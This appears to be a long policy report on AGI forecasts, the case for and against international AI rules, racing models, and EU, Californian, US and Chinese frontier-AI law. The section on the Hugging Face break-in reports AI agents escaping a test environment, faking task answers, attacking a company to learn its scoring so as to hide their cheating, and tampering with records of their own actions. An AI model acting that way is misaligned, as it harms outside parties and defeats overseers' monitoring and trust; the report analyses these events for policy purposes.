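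On 10 November, in the amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further a few days earlier. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

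### Four ways to forecast AGI

The largest surveys of experts come from AI Impacts, a research group that contacted researchers who had published at the main AI conferences. In late 2023, 2,778 of them answered. The survey asked half the group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 69-year gap between the 2023 answers suggests that many researchers had no settled view. Those answers also came before reasoning models.

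Prediction platforms keep a public record of who was right and let people update their forecasts at any time. On Metaculus, one of the best known, the main AGI question requires a single system that can pass a long conversation test, pass exams, write programs and assemble a model car by controlling a robot. In 2020, forecasters there thought this was about fifty years away, but by early 2025 their median forecast was around 2031. Such forecasts react quickly to news, but participants can see and copy one another's predictions. The question could also remain unresolved for years after AI has transformed office work if robots still struggle to assemble the model car.

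Trend extrapolation is more transparent, and it has worked well recently. Ho and colleagues' 2025 trend implied that time horizons would grow about 7.6-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would lead to roughly 30 hours by November 2026. This is close to METR's figure of 27 hours, although METR used different tasks. The method's weakness is that someone still has to decide which time horizon counts as AGI.

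Detailed scenarios describe how events might unfold month by month. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company as it automates its own research. Scenario writers have to explain how one step leads to the next, and readers can check the predictions as the dates pass. But even if each step is likely, the whole sequence can be unlikely, and a vivid story can make people forget this.

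### Why forecasts moved in November

METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts by more than a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, a speed the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach until five months later. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

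They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would keep its AI researchers over the best human team in the world if it had to choose. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That standard is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so the chance of AGI by then should be at least as high.

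Several methods support the 2027 date. A straight-line projection of recent progress in research judgement gives the summer of 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027. An exponential fit to employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate.

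Most of these methods use data from one company about the same few months, so they are less independent than they look. The February date deserves the least confidence, because it comes from a model that had assigned such a low probability to today's conditions. Discarding the simulations that didn't match those conditions doesn't fix the cause of the mismatch, which Lifland and colleagues could not identify.

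| Forecaster | When made | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | Early 2025 | One system passing four tests, including robotics | Median around 2031 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | April 2025 | AGI | 2045 or later |
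| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Forecasters have also revised their views toward slower progress. Greenblatt thought models might reach an 8-hour horizon by the summer of 2025. When GPT-5 came out at just over 2 hours, he concluded that very fast progress was less likely. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, which now looks too low. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI later, to around 2030, in late 2025 because progress seemed slower than in his scenario, then moved it earlier again this year. People who follow the evidence closely have therefore changed their forecasts by years after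 a few months of data. That is reasonable when the data are this informative, but it also means the November forecasts could easily move again.

### Why some people expect decades

Erdil and Besiroglu argued on a podcast in April 2025 that AGI was probably at least two decades away. They thought that AI still lacked several abilities, such as carrying out long projects and acting sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings, and that each earlier ability had taken a huge increase in compute. That growth can't continue for long, because if compute grew 4.5-fold a year and chips did not get cheaper, a $1 billion training run today would be followed in five years by one costing about $1.8 trillion. They also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much, because research depends on experiments and data as well as ideas.

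Events in 2026 have weakened the argument about compute, since better methods seem to have produced much of the recent progress. Long projects have also become less of an obstacle, at least in software. The argument about experiments holds up better, because METR's published evidence doesn't show how far a company can get before it runs short of chips.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect its large economic effects to take decades even if the models keep improving quickly. Hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, partly because mistakes there can have serious consequences, and much of what workers know comes from practice and has never been written down. Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks. The two researchers' argument is mostly about how AI spreads,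 so it is compatible with a laboratory building AGI soon. It also applies to AGI itself if a system needs years of real use to learn to match people at their jobs.

The history of the field is also a reason for caution. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1965 was wrong by at least four decades, and he too was extrapolating from programs that handled well-defined problems impressively. Today's models can do a much broader range of things than his programs could, but their most impressive results are still in mathematics and code. METR's judgement tasks may provide the most useful results to watch over the next year. An AI that could replace the best human research team by the end of 2027 should be able to design at least one test that METR wants to use well before then.

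## The case for common international rules, and the case against

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, but the argument for common international rules depends less on the date than on two claims. The first is that an AI system built in one country can do serious harm in others. The second is that each country has reasons to be less careful than it would like. If both are true, national laws will leave everyone poorly protected. Opponents doubt at least one of these claims, or think that global rules would create dangers of their own.

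### Rules for AGI and rules for uses of AI

Laws on particular uses of AI, such as reading hospital scans, sorting job applications or recognising faces for the police, mainly protect people in the country that passes them. Countries can reasonably differ on these laws, for example on how much privacy to give up for better policing. Rules for AGI would instead apply to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. They might cover how a company tests a model, protects its weights from theft, contains agents during experiments and reports accidents.

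Harmonisation means making countries' rules the same, or similar enough that complying with one country's rules counts as complying in another. It is much easier to justify for rules on building powerful models than for rules on everyday uses. If Portugal has a poor law on hiring software, the harm falls on job applicants in Portugal, and Portuguese voters can demand a better law. But people everywhere would be in danger if a Portuguese company let thieves copy a model that could help design a pathogen. Some uses, especially military ones, also do harm across borders.

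### From shared danger to shared rules

The argument for common rules begins with harms that cross borders. An agent that has escaped its developer's control can reach computers anywhere on the internet, and so can a criminal who uses a model to find security holes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A government that allows such a release therefore exposes other countries to the risks without their agreement.

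Concentrated power can also reach across borders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that he is terrified of "AI-enabled authoritarianism" and that AI companies are the next tier of risk. These companies control large data centres and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Sudden economic change is a weaker reason for common AGI rules. A country that earns part of its income from call-centre work or software could lose that income to a model built abroad, with the profits and taxes going elsewhere. But trade and tax agreements may suit that problem better than rules on how to build models.

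Developers may also move to countries with looser rules. If one country requires a year of testing and another requires none, a company has a reason to work in the second. It can't easily move a data centre or thousands of staff, so a threat to leave is often a bluff. But it can choose where to build its next data centre, and investors can back a rival in the laxer country.

The people at risk also have little say. American and Chinese developers produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. A Kenyan or a Brazilian can suffer from a decision made in California or Hangzhou but can't vote out the officials who allowed it. But they can also benefit from the models without paying to develop them.

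Finally, the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one makes that mistake is 64%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But very few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, so an agreement could be useful without including all of them.

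### The race as a two-player game

Each country may also fear that it will lose the lead if it is careful. A simple game with invented numbers shows how this fear can lead two countries to move fast even though both would rather be careful. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one moves fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both move fast, each gets 2. Each country that moves fast also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers both countries' results by L. In the table, country A's result comes first.

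| | B is careful | B moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1 − L, 4 − L |
| A moves fast | 4 − L, 1 − L | 2 − 2L, 2 − 2L |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 − L by racing. If B races, A gets 1 − L by being careful and 2 − 2L by racing. Either way, racing adds 1 to A's payoff and subtracts L, so A races whenever L is less than 1, and so does B. With L at 0.5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. When L is greater than 1, each country does better by being careful, whatever the other does.

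Each country considers only its own loss when deciding whether to race. Suppose 100 other countries build no AI and also lose 0.5 for each fast mover. Each country that races then causes them a total loss of 50, which doesn't affect its decision. A common rule could remove the incentive to race with a penalty for moving fast of more than 1 − L, which is 0.5 in this example. The penalty would have to apply to both countries, because if only A faced it, B would still race.

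Disagreement about the danger can keep the race going. If A believes L is 0.5 and B believes it is 1.5, A races and B doesn't, and B faces a risk it considers unacceptable. Once one country is racing, the world is already in danger, so a second may add only half as much risk as the first. In that case, a country that thinks L is between 1 and 2 will be careful if its rival is careful, but will race if its rival races. B would then race because A does, despite believing that the race is a terrible idea. If both believed that L was 1.5, they could safely stay careful, provided each trusted the other to do the same.

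Some company leaders describe their position much like B's. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

The game also assumes that the winner's prize is large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people who favour racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If racing alone brought 2.5 instead of 4, racing against a careful rival would never be the better choice, even with no risk of disaster. Persuading governments that the prize is smaller than they think might do as much good as a penalty.

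### More detailed models of racing

In the game above, a country is either careful or fast. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses:

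s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Here n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If the two rivals were half as hostile (e = 0.5), they would choose complete safety. The model is therefore an argument for mergers and joint projects as well as limits on what each team may do.

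It also has the surprising result that secrecy can make the race safer. If the two bitter rivals each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it is the same if they learn each other's too. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut corners. This would be a serious objection to rules requiring companies to disclose what their models can do, but it depends on small leads deciding the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when small leads matter less, because teams that find they are far apart compete less fiercely.

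Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can at any time change how fast they develop their technology. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low and keep to the pace of safety research when it is high, even if no government requires it. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

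Rules may still be needed despite this result, because the firms in the model care only about their profits. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. If they start level with safety research, both firms would do better by racing than by keeping pace with it as long as the risk is below 5% a year. A 5% yearly risk adds up to about a 40% chance of disaster within ten years. The rest of the world would presumably accept only a much lower risk.

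Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Anthropic, for example, already has internal models well ahead of the ones it sells.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe kind. Unsafe choices increased a participant's own risk, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. The results suggest that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind can all lead people to choose unsafe development, whatever their general taste for risk. But volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor guide to how governments would behave, and the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who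 took it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been unsolvable. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman called it "a significant security incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

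Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had already found a way to fake answers to the problems, and attacked the company mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the events at OpenAI's request, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

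About a week after the break-in, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruders had affected any OpenAI data. It found the evidence on 20 July and announced its agents' involvement the next day.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing, so the incident was not a loss of control in the sense of people being unable to stop a system. But it is strong evidence that a leading developer's agents can harm an outside company without anyone intending it, and that the developer may not notice. It is weaker evidence for international rules, because both companies are based in the United States, where American law could have covered it, and the published accounts don't show that competitive pressure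 caused it. Still, the same attack could have hit a company in another country. The outside review also happened only because OpenAI asked for it, and it covered only the week from 7 to 13 July.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest assessment of the risks. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

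Bengio and colleagues found the firmest evidence for harms that were already happening. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and hacking, and attackers linked to states also use it for hacking. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the security holes in real software. It was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Those results justify caution but don't prove that a novice could succeed, since making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill.

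The evidence on jobs was mixed. AI had not affected overall employment, but demand for junior workers had fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The experts disagreed sharply about loss of control. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought AI would never have the necessary abilities or that people would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concluded that existing systems could not cause a severe loss of control because they failed on long tasks and had evaded oversight only in simple laboratory settings.

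That conclusion is now out of date in places. The report's evidence stops in late 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. The Hugging Face agents also tampered with records of their own actions at a real company. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, a separate UN-backed scientific panel warned in September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling". These developments make it harder to dismiss the risk as something seen only in laboratories, but they don't show that an irreversible loss of control is likely.

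### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can do serious harm but reject much of the argument that this harm calls for global controls. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the slow spread of AI through society would give people time to notice problems and respond. People would also have many ways to control AI besides giving it the right goals, such as auditing and monitoring it, installing automatic cut-offs, and giving each program only the access it needs.

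Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from harm. Resilience against AI-assisted hacking, for example, means fixing software faster and keeping good backups. It works regardless of who built the model or where they live, so it needs no treaty. Policies that restrict who may build powerful AI depend on every restriction holding. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such policies create single points of failure and concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to continue. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction" and against trying to prevent all harm.

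Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. Opponents of common rules can point out that the failures were in isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary security problems, and that OpenAI responded by strengthening both. Astra, released later, attacked no unauthorised targets in OpenAI's tests. Supporters can point out that a company with strong reasons to protect its reputation had not put adequate controls in place. That failure is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's verdict on catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank: "We have work to do but we're on track."

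Resilience also works best when the first disaster is small enough to learn from. A country can recover from a hacked hospital and protect the next one, but it might not get a second chance after the release of a very deadly pathogen. Slow adoption doesn't help much either, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model and doesn't have to wait for hospitals and courts to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because society would give up benefits and create powerful institutions to fight a danger that didn't exist. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which mistake would be easier to undo. A government can repeal an unnecessary testing rule, but might find it very hard to dismantle a world authority with power over all advanced computing.

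### Rules fixed too early

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose rules that don't work if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. A treaty makes early mistakes harder to correct because many countries have to agree to any change. A treaty that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Tests also become outdated quickly, now that models can often recognise when they are being tested.

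The speed of AI progress is a problem for any law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that within four years AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code. A treaty could take that long to negotiate. Supporters of common rules can reply that slow diplomacy is a reason to begin early, and that an agreement can keep its aims fixed while letting experts revise the technical details.

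Different national rules also work as experiments. If one country requires outside audits, another makes companies pay for the damage they cause and a third does neither, everyone can compare the results. A single global rule removes the comparison, and any flaw in it affects every country. Bengio and colleagues list reduced experimentation among the drawbacks of coordination, along with limits on national sovereignty and long negotiations between countries with different values. They also list drawbacks of not coordinating, including incompatible standards that split markets or make safety measures less effective.

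The argument for letting countries experiment with their own rules is convincing for uses of AI. A country that tries a lenient rule for medical chatbots mostly risks its own patients' health, and other countries can learn from the results. The argument is less convincing for frontier models, because if one country's rules fail to contain a model, the harm might spread to others. Countries could still agree on minimum rules for dangerous models and experiment with stricter ones.

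### Who would hold the power

Countries and companies would want to control an authority that could stop any country from training a powerful model. A large country could dominate it, or companies could influence it to keep out competitors. Nobody could escape its mistakes by moving abroad. If AI makes whoever controls it more powerful, a monopoly run by a global body could be as dangerous as one run by a company.

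Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Other critics fear that government rules would mainly protect the leading companies. This is a good reason to keep those companies from writing the rules, but a proposal can be right even if it benefits the company making it.

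Common rules don't require a single powerful authority. Countries follow shared standards for aviation safety, but national authorities certify aircraft and license pilots. A similar arrangement for AI would give less power to a central body, but enforcement against a country that cheats would be weaker.

Poorer countries have a further reason to be suspicious of common rules, because a limit on training new models could preserve the lead of the countries that already have good ones. Expensive tests would also be easiest for the largest companies to afford. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compared with more than half in some other countries. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw argues that fair access to computing power and data is essential, as is responsible openness of models.

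Poorer countries have less money to defend their hospitals and banks from AI-assisted attacks, and little influence over the laws of the countries where developers work. Leaving everything to national law wouldn't solve either problem. An international agreement could give these countries a say in the rules and access to models in return for joining. If it only restricts them, they will have good reason to stay out.

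### Acting alone

A government can show restraint without waiting for the rest of the world. In the two-player game with L at 0.5, a country that stays careful while its rival races gets 0.5 instead of 1, and its rival gets 3.5 instead of 1, which is why governments hesitate. But the 100 outside countries would each lose 0.5 instead of 1, so restraint by one country still makes everyone else safer.

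Countries can also put conditions on access to their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants every country to require licences, make companies liable for harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Each country could begin this without a treaty, which matters because in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Rules in a large market could change how foreign companies behave everywhere, but companies might withdraw their services from a small one. Market rules also wouldn't affect military projects or developers that don't want to sell there.

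Restraint by one side can lead rivals to hold back too, even without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a firm that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. This can easily fail in their July model, where stopping is permanent. Both firms may keep going until disaster strikes if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. A government that paused its own AI projects would therefore need a way to prove quickly to its rivals that it had done so.

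## National and regional laws, and where they diverge

A company that builds a frontier model faces different rules in each large market. The European Union has the most demanding law for these models. California has a narrower one, the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises, and China regulates services offered to the public and the content they may generate. These governments also disagree about which models are powerful enough to need special rules.

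### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

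The Act sets stricter duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because many European businesses use it. In either case, the developer must test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

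The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on frontier AI safety and followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

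*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before or when it releases such a model, a developer must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

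SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

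California's SB 53 is better at revealing what large AI developers do about safety than at making them do more. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework, but the developer writes that framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires safety practices good enough for the risks, and that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own commitments.

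New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. A developer covered by California's SB 53 has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

### Washington's changing position

Congress has not passed a comparable law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary contact between developers and the government before a model's release, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

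The government's actions that month were less voluntary. It effectively stopped Anthropic from offering its most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. FGS Global reported that officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that holding the whole industry to that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models were still offline in late June, though Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. Such powers give a government real control over developers, but without published criteria, companies can't know beforehand what will count as safe enough, and other countries have no rule to copy.

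Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more formal approach on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to report on their models and pay for outside audits, with civil penalties for breaking key duties (DLA Piper's *US Federal*). It would also override certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

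On 29 September Trump and the heads of several companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check whether they work, and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditor's reports.

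Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The arrangement resembles corporate financial auditing, in which outside auditors report to a board committee. But courts and regulators can punish a company for false accounts, and this document has no penalties. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. How well the arrangement works will depend largely on whether the auditors publish their findings, and on the committee of about ten people that Trump said would oversee it.

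### China's rules

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size, but not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

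Much of the assessment concerns content. The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban material that incites people to overthrow the state, along with discrimination, violence and false information. A national technical standard sets out tests for these requirements. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

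These rules are stricter than America's in requiring a provider to satisfy officials before launching a public service. They are also looser, because they have no compute threshold and the Measures would not apply to a laboratory that trained and used a very powerful model only internally. The government has published guidance that discusses loss of control, but following it is voluntary.

### One model under four sets of rules

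Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, six operations per parameter for each token, gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is 2.4 times the EU's line and about a quarter of California's.

| Rules | Trigger | Is the model covered? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Yes, if offered in the EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
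| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No | $1 million per violation |
| White House commitment | The company's signature | Only if a signatory built it | None |
| China's Interim Measures | A public service in mainland China | Only if offered there | Set by other Chinese laws |

The developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents to EU regulators. It would have no obligations for this model under California's SB 53, however high the developer's revenue. Another 7.6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the model up to California's compute threshold.

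Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total number of parameters can overstate the compute used in training. If this model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, its training would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, and the EU would not presume systemic risk either. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 doesn't mention that compute, so regulators in the EU and California could calculate different totals for the same model.

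### What Anthropic's figures mean for compute thresholds

Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many used considerably fewer, and the figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts compute in broadly the same way, so most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside its definition of a frontier model.

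The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would still have duties under SB 53 for those two models, but not for models trained with less compute than that, even ones that may be nearly as capable.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Our World in Data reported in December that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26, which would put it far above both thresholds. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Estimates for other companies may therefore be wrong too, and in practice regulators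 depend on developers to count their compute honestly.

A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to greater ability as methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that each year developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10^25, and after roughly 15 months with 10^25. Lowering California's threshold to the EU's level would therefore offset little more than a year of such progress. Meanwhile, the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so more models far from the frontier will cross either threshold.

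Anthropic described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

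Even with a lower threshold, SB 53 might not have required that break-in to be reported. Its reporting rule covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk only on the scale described above. The state's best remaining argument would be that the agents deceived their developer to get around its monitoring. The state would also have to show that the deception happened outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

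### Other ways to decide which models to cover

The big advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training begins, so regulators can ask for precautions while a model is being built and cannot yet be tested. Most of the other proposed triggers are less certain in advance but closer to what regulators care about.

- Money. Anthropic (2026), in a framework addressed mainly to the US government, would cover a developer of models above 10^25 operations if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This spares small companies and universities, but a small team with an unusually efficient method would escape.
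- Measured ability. The same framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. This is the most direct trigger. It comes late, however, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
- Designation by an official body, as in the EU. This can catch a small but dangerous model, though the company may not know beforehand that it will be covered.
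- Pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports sharing such data, but loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- The speed at which AI accelerates research. McCandlish thinks policy should consider this as well as the size of a training run.

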